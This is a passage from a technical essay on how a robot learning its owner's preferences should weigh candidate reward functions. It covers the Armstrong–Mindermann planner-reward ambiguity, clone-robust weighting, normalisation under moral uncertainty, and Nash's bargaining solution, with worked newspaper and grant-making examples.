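Symmetry justifies giving two candidates exactly equal weight only if swapping them changes nothing relevant. More often, the swap changes very little. A nearly perfect symmetry may not justify nearly equal weights, and even nearly equal weights may not make a robot behave much as it would with exactly equal ones.

### The perverse owner

People don't always act in their own interests, so a learner has to infer how they choose as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents how a person chooses as a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ explains $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

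Now define another planner, $-p$, which treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)$$

The pairs $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ produce the same policy. Suppose the owner tidies the hall every evening. They may like a tidy hall and act accordingly, or they may like a messy hall but have a planner that always leads them to act against their preferences.

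However long we watch the owner, we can't distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Phoning the owner won't help either, because answering a question is also behaviour, and both pairs predict the same answer.

Most of us would dismiss the perverse owner as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a learner could dismiss it as too complicated. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. We can turn a program for either pair into a program for the other by adding a few instructions that negate both parts. If those instructions take at most $c$ bits, then

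$$|K(p,R)-K(-p,-R)|\le c$$

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity doesn't distinguish a reasonable human reward function from its negative. They don't expect other measures of simplicity to solve the problem, such as ones that also count a program's running time.

### Comparable is not equal

Two pairs of comparable complexity can have very unequal weights, because the usual simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$. A difference of $c$ bits allows odds of $2^c$ to 1 in either direction. One bit gives odds of 2 to 1, and ten bits, little more than a single character of text, gives 1,024 to 1.

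Even a tiny inequality can completely determine what the robot does. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under $R$, so that its expected return under $-R$ is $-V(\pi)$. With equal weights, every policy has an expected return of zero, and the robot has no reason to do one thing rather than another. With weights of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ on $R$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ on $-R$, the expected return is

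$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)V(\pi)-\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)V(\pi)=2\varepsilon V(\pi)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, the best policy for $R$ maximises this, so the robot behaves as if it were certain of $R$. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the robot chooses the worst policy for $R$. A one-bit difference between the lengths of the shortest programs could therefore decide whether the robot tidies the hall or wrecks it, and changing the programming language could reverse that difference. As with the newspapers, no further observation can change the odds.

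We could object that the same trick works on any theory. A physicist could change the initial conditions of the universe on paper and add a clause to the laws that undoes the change. Simplicity is still useful in physics, because the version without the extra clause is shorter. By the same reasoning, the sensible owner should get more weight than the perverse one, and any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough.

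But this reply assumes that the shorter program contains the sensible reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the owner consists of a function that measures discomfort and a procedure that minimises it. This is a natural way to describe someone who avoids discomfort, and engineers often write programs that minimise a function. A robot that takes this function to be the owner's reward function will make the owner as uncomfortable as possible. In physics, either version would do, because both make the same predictions, but the robot has to separate the function from the procedure and maximise it.

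Some odder planner-reward pairs are also among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. Lazzati and Metelli derived this same reward function as the average for a demonstrator who has visited every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair is more complex than these, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of the effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for this is less convincing than the proof about $R$ and $-R$, which does not depend on the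 conjecture. They show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a reasonable pair might still be the shortest way to generate it.

They conclude that designers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour could establish. One such assumption, that people tend to choose what they want over its opposite, rules out the perverse owner. It also means that the two pairs were never strictly interchangeable, because swapping them replaces a belief we hold about people with one we reject.

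Evidence about how a person reaches decisions might also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Here the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

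If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. One version uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning, and bets when that chance is above a half. The other uses Bob's behaviour to estimate her chance of winning, and bets when it is below a half. But we could tell from the code which version Alice is only if the variables represent what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

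### How much can a small tilt cost?

The sudden switch from serving $R$ to serving $-R$ loses less expected return than it might seem to. Let $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under any two candidates $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $D(\pi)=V_1(\pi)-V_2(\pi)$. Suppose the robot uses equal weights when the right weight on $R_1$ is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be positive or negative. If $U(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under equal weights, its expected return under the right weights is $U(\pi)+\varepsilon D(\pi)$.

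Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the robot chooses and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the right weights. The robot's expected loss is

$$\big[U(\pi^*)-U(\hat\pi)\big]+\varepsilon\big[D(\pi^*)-D(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;|\varepsilon|\,\big(\max_\pi D(\pi)-\min_\pi D(\pi)\big)$$

The first bracket can't be positive, because the robot chose $\hat\pi$ to maximise $U$. So the loss is at most $|\varepsilon|$ times the spread of $V_1-V_2$ across policies. The same proof works if the robot starts from weights other than one half.

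In the version of the newspaper problem where the cellar scores 4, recycling and starting a second crate both have an expected score of 5 under equal weights. The difference $V_1-V_2$ is 10 for recycling, 0 for the cellar and $-10$ for the second crate, so its spread is 20. If the right weight on $R_1$ is 0.51, the bound on the loss is $0.01\times20=0.2$. The robot loses exactly that much if it breaks the tie by starting a second crate, because the expected score is then 4.9 instead of the 5.1 it would get from recycling.

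The robot can still do considerable harm when the expected loss is small. If the owner wants the papers gone, a robot that starts a second crate scores 0 instead of 10. Correcting the weights would hardly reduce this risk, since a robot that recycles still has a 49% chance of scoring 0. Asking the owner would remove the risk. At a weight of 0.51, an answer raises the expected score by $10-5.1=4.9$ points, far more than the 0.2 the robot can lose by ignoring the tilt. Asking is not a remedy in the case of the perverse owner.

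The robot can't find a safe compromise either. Under $R$, a policy falls short of the best by $\max V-V(\pi)$. Under $-R$, it falls short by $V(\pi)-\min V$. The two shortfalls add up to the full range from worst to best, so one of them is at least half that range whatever the robot does. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If the learner can't rule out any reward function, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

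The spread of $V_1-V_2$ can be much larger for a robot with more options. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can change what a person pursues. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever the person pursues afterwards is what they really want. Leaving the person alone scores 10 under either hypothesis. Giving them a new goal that is very easy to satisfy scores 9.9 by their original reward function and 100 under the unlikely hypothesis. The expected score of changing the person is then $0.99\times9.9+0.01\times100=10.8$, so the robot does it. If the original reward function is correct, the person loses only 0.1 points, but the robot has changed their goal because of a hypothesis it considers very unlikely. If manipulation is worse than a loss of 0.1 points suggests, the scores are wrong, and the bound does not protect against that.

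### Nearly identical candidates

A slight difference between candidates can also cause a large change in the weights. In the earlier example, a designer split $R_2$ into two versions with the same scores, so the two could be merged again. Suppose instead that one version gives the second crate a score of 10 and the other gives it 9.9. These are different reward functions, so they can't be merged as duplicates. If each candidate gets equal weight, the view that the owner is saving the papers now gets 2/3 instead of 1/2.

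Merging exact duplicates doesn't solve this. The weight is then 1/2 when the scores are identical but jumps to 2/3 as soon as they differ at all, so the tilt doesn't shrink as the versions become more alike.

Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and under a good voting rule, adding clones shouldn't change the result. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) applied this idea to learning from human preferences, treating the answers people compare, rather than candidate reward functions, as the clones. They call a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model, with a penalty on large rewards, isn't robust in this sense.

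This happens because the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate, which is the probability that people prefer an answer to one picked at random from the list. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer a description of Paris's museums to one of its cafés, 60% prefer the museums to the bridges, and 75% prefer the cafés to the bridges. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a half, the museums have an average win rate of 0.567 and the cafés 0.55. Adding a near-copy of the answer about bridges raises the museums to 0.575 and the cafés to 0.6, so the cafés take the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

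Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with the same model playing three types of annotator. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mentioned romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions that mentioned art got the highest average reward. They ran the experiment to show that the problem can occur, and they say it doesn't show how common clones are in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats robustness to clones as a natural first benchmark for this kind of learning, because generated text regularly contains near-copies.

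Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to give each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. They prove that the weighted method is robust. In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. They then add a near-copy of one answer:

| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
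|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The distant answers keep most of their weight, as intended, but the near-copy takes almost all of the original's weight. If we move the copy closer, to a distance $\delta$ from the corner, the original's weight is $\delta/4$, which shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. If the copy is exact, the two get 0.1875 each. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) criticises the method for this kind of jump.

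They also show that some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose we want the total weight of a tight cluster to approach the weight of a single point as the cluster shrinks, and we want points in symmetrical positions to have equal weights. Take one isolated point and a distant cluster of three. If the three form a shrinking equilateral triangle, the cluster gets 1/2 in the limit and each of its members gets 1/6. But if two of the three merge before the third joins them, the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. So points in almost the same place can have very different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider this unfair to near-clones, so they drop the requirement on the cluster's total weight and require only that adding a clone leave the weights of distant points almost unchanged.

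A designer weighing reward functions can make the opposite choice. Fairness between tasks may matter in a benchmark, but giving one version of $R_2$ more weight than another wrongs nobody. If all the versions give each policy nearly the same expected return, the cluster's total weight affects the robot's expected scores and behaviour, but how that weight is divided hardly changes them.

A later method can be applied directly to the newspapers. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) designed it, in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, to stop people from dominating an online feed by posting many variations of one message. The method links any two items less than a threshold $r$ apart. Items linked to exactly the same others form a class, and each class gets equal weight, split equally among its members. The method then averages the resulting weights over a range of thresholds.

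Let the two versions of $R_2$ be a distance $\delta$ apart, with $R_1$ much further away, and let the threshold range uniformly from 0 to 1. When $r$ is below $\delta$, there are three classes and $R_1$ gets 1/3. When $r$ is above $\delta$, the two versions form one class and $R_1$ gets 1/2. Its average weight is

$$\frac{\delta}{3}+\frac{1-\delta}{2}=\frac12-\frac{\delta}{6}$$

For versions that differ by 0.1, this is about 0.483. The weight now approaches 1/2 smoothly as the versions become identical. However, Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user, and we also have to choose the largest threshold, so someone still has to judge when two views of the owner count as one. If we had set that threshold at 0.1, $R_1$ would have got 1/3.

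### Would slight evidence tip the balance?

The small-improvement test checks whether a designer gives two candidates exactly equal credence. If so, any evidence for one of them should make it more probable than the other. Suppose the designer learns that recycling is slightly more common on the owner's street than elsewhere, and that this fact is 5% more likely if the owner wants the papers gone. A credence of exactly 0.5 in $R_1$ should rise to $1.05/2.05$, or about 0.512. But many people in the designer's position would feel just as undecided as before, which suggests that their credence was never exactly 0.5.

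The test distinguishes two states of mind in which people say "fifty-fifty". With the two suitcases bound for the airport and the dump, a faint smell of rubbish from one of them breaks the tie. With the newspapers, a designer may say 0.5 because the considerations are too hard to compare, and adding another weak one doesn't make the comparison easier.

A defender of exact credences can reply that someone can be undecided and still have a credence slightly above one half. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ambiguous evidence requires at most uncertainty about what to believe. Suppose the designer isn't sure whether the evidence supports a credence in $R_1$ of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, considers these equally plausible, and uses their average of 0.5. The news about the street raises each of the five a little, and the average becomes about 0.511. Two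 of the five are still below one half, so the designer can lean very slightly towards $R_1$ while remaining quite unsure whether the evidence favours it.

Some philosophers prefer to represent such a designer by a set of probabilities. Carr replies that a range such as 0.2 to 0.8 is as arbitrary as a single number, since nothing in the evidence explains why it should stop at 0.8 and not 0.80001. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, because people without them may turn down a series of bets that would together guarantee a gain.

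These replies show that we can fail the test and still have exact credences, but not that those credences should be equal. If the designer would feel equally undecided at 0.49 and 0.51, the feeling is no evidence for 0.5 in particular. But the robot will treat the number as exact. In the version where the cellar scores 4, it will recycle the papers because of what it hears about the neighbours, even though the same fact left its designer undecided.

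### When small differences wash out

A slight asymmetry sometimes hardly matters, because the process that produces the outcome nearly erases it. Henri Poincaré's example was a roulette wheel with alternating red and black sectors of equal size. We know little about how hard the croupier spins it, but a slightly harder spin changes the result from red to black, and a slightly harder one still changes it back. Unless the probability of a spin changes sharply with such small differences in force, red and black are about equally probable.

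We can make this precise. Let each sector have width $w$, and let the total angle that the wheel turns have a density that rises to a single peak of height $h$ and then falls. Comparing each red sector with the black one next to it gives

$$\left|P(\text{red})-\tfrac12\right|\le wh$$

Suppose there are 36 sectors of 10 degrees each, and the angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one full turn. The curve then peaks at about 0.0011 per degree, so the chance of red is within about 1.1 percentage points of one half, wherever the curve is centred. Mathematicians call this the method of arbitrary functions, because we can choose the density of the spin almost arbitrarily.

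The method removes asymmetries in the spin but not in the wheel. If red sectors cover 51% of the wheel, the chance of red will be close to 51%. However, a croupier who can control the spin to within a degree or two can choose the colour.

Jaynes used a related argument to predict how tossed straws would fall. Any departure from his prediction would require us to produce different distributions of chords on neighbouring circles, and if we can't reliably hit a circle at all, we are even less able to do that. Similarly, keeping part of a pack's original order through a thorough shuffle requires very fine control over the cards. Jaynes had no general proof that an invariant solution will match observed frequencies, but he found no counterexample in about a dozen problems. He also required the problem statement to include every circumstance that common sense tells us might influence the result,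 so that whatever it omits reflects a real lack of control.

A few of a person's preferences may form in this way. If someone bought two identical mugs and came to think of one as theirs because it was nearer the front of the cupboard on the first morning, their preference came from small accidents that could easily have gone the other way. But choices that look accidental can have a systematic bias. When people chose between two identical boxes, handedness tilted their choices to about 60%.

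Most of what people care about doesn't depend on accidents that alternate so finely. Whether someone saves old newspapers depends on how much storage they have, whether their parents saved things, and whether the council collects paper. Adding storage space a little at a time doesn't switch someone back and forth between saving and recycling. These influences push steadily in one direction, and many push whole neighbourhoods the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This is only indirect evidence about values, but if culture shapes how people explain behaviour, it probably also shapes what they want. Evolution has also pushed human goals in particular directions, but we can't simply infer those goals from what evolution selects for, because the two are certainly not the same.

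We may not know which way these influences push in a particular case, so a designer might still assign a probability of one half to a single owner's preference. But across many owners, the errors will not average out as they would over many spins of a wheel. Suppose a company sells 1,000 newspaper robots that all recycle. If each household's preference were independent, about 500 owners would lose papers they wanted. If a shared influence makes 90% of households agree, but we don't know which way, the number is either 100 or 900. The average is still 500, but the company could be wrong about nearly all the owners at once.

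The history of human values gives no reason to think the perverse owner more or less likely than the ordinary one. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, and an owner who wants $R$ behaves exactly like one who wants $-R$ and always fails to get it. Parents and neighbours also respond only to what a child says and does. A designer who rejects the perverse owner therefore has to rely on an assumption about what it means to want something.

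## What does equal weight mean when rewards have no common unit?

Giving two candidates equal probability doesn't give them equal influence over what the robot does. Suppose there are three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which score $R_1=(1,\,0.6,\,0)$ under one candidate and $R_2=(0,\,0.6,\,1)$ under the other. With equal weights, the expected scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the robot chooses $b$. Multiplying $R_1$ by 10 gives $(10,\,6,\,0)$, which represents exactly the same preferences, even between gambles, but the expected scores become 5, 3.3 and 0.5, and the robot chooses $a$. If we multiply $R_1$ by $k$, the robot chooses $c$ when $k$ is below 2/3, $b$ when $k$ is between 2/3 and 3/2, and $a$ when $k$ is above 3/2.

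Changing the weights doesn't help. Let the weights be any fixed positive numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose option $x$ beats option $y$ by $d_1>0$ under $R_1$, while $y$ beats $x$ by $d_2>0$ under $R_2$. If we multiply the reward functions by positive numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$, the weighted sum favours $x$ exactly when $w_1c_1d_1>w_2c_2d_2$, that is, when

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2}>\frac{w_2d_2}{w_1d_1}$$

The right side is a fixed positive number, and rescaling can make the left side larger or smaller than it. So for every pair of positive weights, one rescaling makes the robot choose $x$ and another makes it choose $y$. The choice stays the same under every rescaling only if one weight is zero, which means ignoring that candidate.

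The problem also arises when a machine serves several people. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling one person's reward function can change the policy that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. That person's best policy stays the same, so we couldn't detect the doubling by watching them act optimally.

Watching the owner make mistakes doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either. We can infer their size from mistakes only if we know the owner's reliability $\alpha$, and giving $\alpha$ the same value under both candidates is already an assumption about units.

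If the sizes of the numbers mean something beyond the choices they explain, such as how badly the owner would feel, the designer has to get that information from somewhere other than the choices. Otherwise, "equal weight" is undefined until the designer adopts a normalisation, a rule for putting the candidates on a common scale.

An exact symmetry avoids the dilemma, though the newspaper candidates don't have one. In the sitting room, the reflection that turns $R_L$ into $R_R$ also turns $10R_L$ into $10R_R$, so a prior that is invariant under the reflection gives the two chairs the same spread of possible scales as well as the same total probability. This is reasonable if we have no reason to think that people who like the left chair care more about where they sit than people who like the right one.

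### Putting candidates on one scale

Much of the work on normalisation comes from philosophers who ask how to act when we don't know which moral theory is right. A popular answer is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, and we average it over theories just as the robot averages scores over candidates. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* how much the result depends on the choice of unit. Average utilitarianism judges a world by the average wellbeing of its people, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice that affects population size, even if we think it much less likely, because the real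 world contains billions of people. If we scale them to agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism will determine those choices instead.

The simplest normalisation divides each function by its range, the gap between its best and worst scores. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and Alamdari and colleagues describe a version for reward functions that uses the returns of the best and worst policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance by dividing each function by the standard deviation of its scores across the options.

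In the first example, the choice of normalisation makes no difference. Exchanging $a$ and $c$ turns $R_1$ into $R_2$, so any rule that ignores the names of the options rescales both functions by the same factor, and the robot chooses $b$. The rules disagree when there are four options with $R_1=(1,0,0,0)$ and $R_2=(0,1,1,0)$. Both ranges are 1, so normalising to equal range changes neither function, and the first three options tie. The variances are 3/16 and 1/4. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the first option worth 2.31 under $R_1$ and the next two worth 2 under $R_2$, so the robot chooses the first.

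| Quantity made equal | A score of 1 under $R_1$ becomes | A score of 1 under $R_2$ becomes | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | First three tie |
| Variance | 2.31 | 2 | First |
| Average gap between two randomly drawn options | 2.67 | 2 | First |
| Average distance from the median | 4 | 2 | First |
| Mean minus minimum | 4 | 2 | First |
| Maximum minus mean | 1.33 | 2 | Second or third |

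Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli introduced the last two rules to argue that equal range was arbitrary, since other rules looked just as fair. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules because each scales a function and its negative by different amounts. A theory on which a few options are terrible and the rest are fine should carry as much weight as its mirror image, on which a few options are wonderful.

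They reject equal range because of a different case. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Equal range makes lying as bad under the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolute theory were 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces this effect, because a theory that sorts nearly everything into two widely separated groups has a large variance for its range.

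### Which symmetry does equal variance respect?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance with a principle of equal say: theories with equal probability should have equal influence on decisions. Their main argument starts from a uniform function, which gives every option the same score and so has no influence at all. They measure a function's say by its distance from the nearest uniform function. For scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the nearest uniform function gives every option $m$, and the distance is

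$$\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-m)^2}=\sqrt n\,\sigma$$

Equal say then means equal standard deviation, provided we use ordinary straight-line distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead, the same argument requires equal average distance from the median, and if we take the largest difference, it requires equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance partly because it treats all directions in the space of scores alike.

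That is a symmetry, but it is hard to justify from what we know about an owner. Exchanging options preserves all three distances, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Straight-line distance is also preserved by rotations that mix the scores of different options. For example, one such rotation turns $(1,\,0,\,-1)$ into about $(1.15,\,-0.58,\,-0.58)$. No relabelling of the options could do this, because it changes an owner with a second choice into one who likes the other two options equally.

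A second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know how our confidence will be divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount of confidence to one of them. If we want the addition to be equally likely to change the decision whichever theory receives it, we have to scale the theories so that the average gap in value between options is the same under each. If we also count how much the change improves the decision by that theory's standards, we have to equalise the variance of the options' values instead. The proof assumes that our uncertainty is symmetric between options and that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are.

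Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If the stakes are low according to a theory, perhaps we should represent them as low. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say shows anything about how the theories really compare. The objection is especially strong for a robot with one owner, since at most one of its candidate reward functions is correct and the others don't represent anyone who could complain.

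### The list of options matters again

All these normalisations depend on which options the designer lists. In the example with four options, suppose the second and third are the same action under two names. Equal variance then favours the first option only because the designer listed that action twice. Merging the duplicates gives $R_1=(1,0,0)$ and $R_2=(0,1,0)$, and every rule in the table produces a tie.

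*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about the same research project, proves that duplicates never affect equal range but can affect the other rules. Some situations differ only in a detail that affects no candidate's reward, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, and equal variance can give different results depending on whether we count them separately. The post concludes that equal range, the crudest rule, has the best formal properties.

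Equal range is vulnerable to bad options instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally and has four applications to consider:

| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
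| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, since the disease project is better on both views. Suppose the grant-maker gives each view a probability of one half. Without the migraine application, equal range and equal variance both select the disease project. With it, both select the cash transfers, because the −50 increases the range and variance of the first column, so rescaling shrinks the differences between its other scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that no other option beats on both views. That solves this case, though the spread still depends on which of those options are on the list.

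We could also normalise separately for each decision or once for all decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that normalising separately can make choices cyclic. Let three theories score options $A$, $B$ and $C$ as $(0,1,2)$, $(2,0,1)$ and $(1,2,0)$, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When only two options are available, every normalisation rule makes the gap between them the same size under each theory, so the option preferred by theories with more total probability wins. We therefore choose $B$ over $A$, $C$ over $B$, and $A$ over $C$.

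Normalising once for all decisions avoids the circle. It also allows a decision to matter more under one theory than under another, as the choice whether to lie matters more to a follower of Kant. But it requires a probability for every set of options we might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's most basic prior for this, so a designer weighing reward functions would first need a prior over decisions. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, even with such a prior, variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory we have any confidence in.

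Some methods normalise the weights that a person gives to considerations, rather than the scores of options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this to combine different people's preferences about who should receive a heart. It scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1 and then averages them, but notes that the weights could be scaled to add up to 1 instead. The choice of scaling can affect the result. Suppose one person weights two considerations in the ratio 3 to 4, and another cares only about the first. The averaged weights favour the first consideration by 2 to 1 if each person's squared weights add up to 1, and by 2.5 to 1 if the weights do.

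Alamdari and colleagues prefer rules that use only people's rankings of policies, which don't change when rewards are rescaled. They score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies, including randomised ones, that the person likes less. This share also depends on the list of actions. If someone prefers $x$ to $y$, they like doing each half the time better than half of the possible policies. Listing $x$ twice, as two separate actions, reduces that share to a quarter.

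### Nash's product rule

If we multiply scores instead of adding them, symmetry and independence from units can determine an answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but disagree about how. Each has a utility function that we can multiply by any positive number, or shift by any constant, without changing its meaning. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their utilities if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the option $x$ that maximises the product of their gains,

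$$\big(R_1(x)-d_1\big)\big(R_2(x)-d_2\big)$$

among options that leave neither worse off than no agreement. Multiplying $R_1$ by 10 also multiplies $d_1$ by 10, so every product becomes ten times as large and the best option stays the same.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The solution must not depend on either person's unit or zero point. It must be efficient, so the two people never settle on an option if another would be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the solution. If the available pairs of utilities stay the same when we swap the two people, both must gain equally. Nash also assumes that any lottery between available options is available.

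Because each person's utility can be rescaled freely, the proof sets both utilities to zero at no agreement and chooses units so that the option with the largest product has utilities $(1,1)$. No available option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and $(1,1)$ would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose all the options in a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side on the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require $(1,1)$. Removing the extra points doesn't change the solution, so $(1,1)$ also solves the original problem.

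In the first example, let the baseline be the worst score under each candidate, which is 0. The products are 0 for $a$, $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ for $b$ and 0 for $c$, and no lottery does better than $b$. When we multiply $R_1$ by 10, the product for $b$ becomes 3.6 and the others stay at 0, so the robot still chooses $b$.

The answer depends on the baseline, however, and hypotheses about an owner have no obvious equivalent of failing to agree. Suppose the robot could also do nothing, which would score 0.5 under $R_1$ and −0.5 under $R_2$. With this baseline, the product is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for $a$ but only $0.1\times1.1=0.11$ for $b$. A robot that can't randomise now chooses $a$, and one that can randomise puts about 79% of the probability on $a$. Using the worst available score as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because in the grant-making case it makes Nash's rule switch from the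 disease project to the cash transfers when the migraine application arrives, just as the other two rules did.

Nash's rule also does not maximise an expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt extend it to unequal probabilities $p_i$ by raising each gain to the power $p_i$, which is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_i p_i\log\big(R_i(x)-d_i\big)$$

Because of the logarithm, the rule penalises leaving any candidate with a small gain. Suppose only $a$ and $c$ are available and the baseline is 0. Each has a product of 0, but tossing a fair coin between them has a product of 0.25, so the robot prefers the coin to either option. A rule that maximises an expected score can't strictly prefer the coin to both options, because a lottery's expected score is never higher than the score of its better outcome.

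Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this kind of caution dubious. A donor who is torn between helping the poor and helping animals may want to split the money. If each theory's value rises in proportion to spending, Nash's rule ranks tossing a coin for the whole sum equally with splitting it, but most such donors don't want a coin toss. The rule can also give different answers when we consider two unrelated decisions together instead of separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a normalised expected value in their 2019 draft, but the version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the comparison an open question.

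Nash's symmetry condition poses a more basic difficulty for a robot with one owner, because it expresses equal bargaining skill. Two hypotheses about one person can't bargain the way two housemates can over the newspapers. A compromise between the hypotheses is useful only if it gives the actual owner a better prospect.

### Can we compare the units after all?

The other way out of the dilemma is to insist that the units can be compared. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with an everyday example. If we can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert, we may give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, and choosing that friend requires comparing what each would gain.

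Harsanyi's best-known argument for adding utilities uses the principle of indifference. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs it. A moral judgement is the preference of an impartial observer who doesn't know which member of society they will turn out to be. Harsanyi models this ignorance as an equal chance of being each of the $n$ people, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will then rank each situation $x$ by the average,

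$$W(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n u_j(x)$$

Mongin doesn't find it logically compelling to move from impartiality to ignorance, or from ignorance to equal chances. Even if we accept both steps, the argument doesn't establish equal weights. If we multiply each $u_j$ by a different positive number, the new functions represent the same preferences and satisfy all the axioms, but the weights in the formula are no longer $1/n$. The equal chances fix only the probabilities, so how much each person counts still depends on the choice of units.

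A related theorem of Harsanyi's has the same gap. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify adding up many users' utilities when training a language model on their preferences. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the social ranking treats users symmetrically. But we can treat two users' utility functions symmetrically only if we know how to convert the units of one into the units of the other.

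Harsanyi uses psychology to relate different people's units of utility. People differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, education and experience. He writes person $i$'s utility as $V(A_i,R_i)$, where $A_i$ is their circumstances, $R_i$ lists these causes (it is not a reward function), and $V$ represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know $V$ only roughly, so we will make mistakes when we compare people's utilities, especially if their backgrounds are very different from ours. Harsanyi argues that such mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless, but he concedes that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much other people enjoy a kind of abstract art that we don't.

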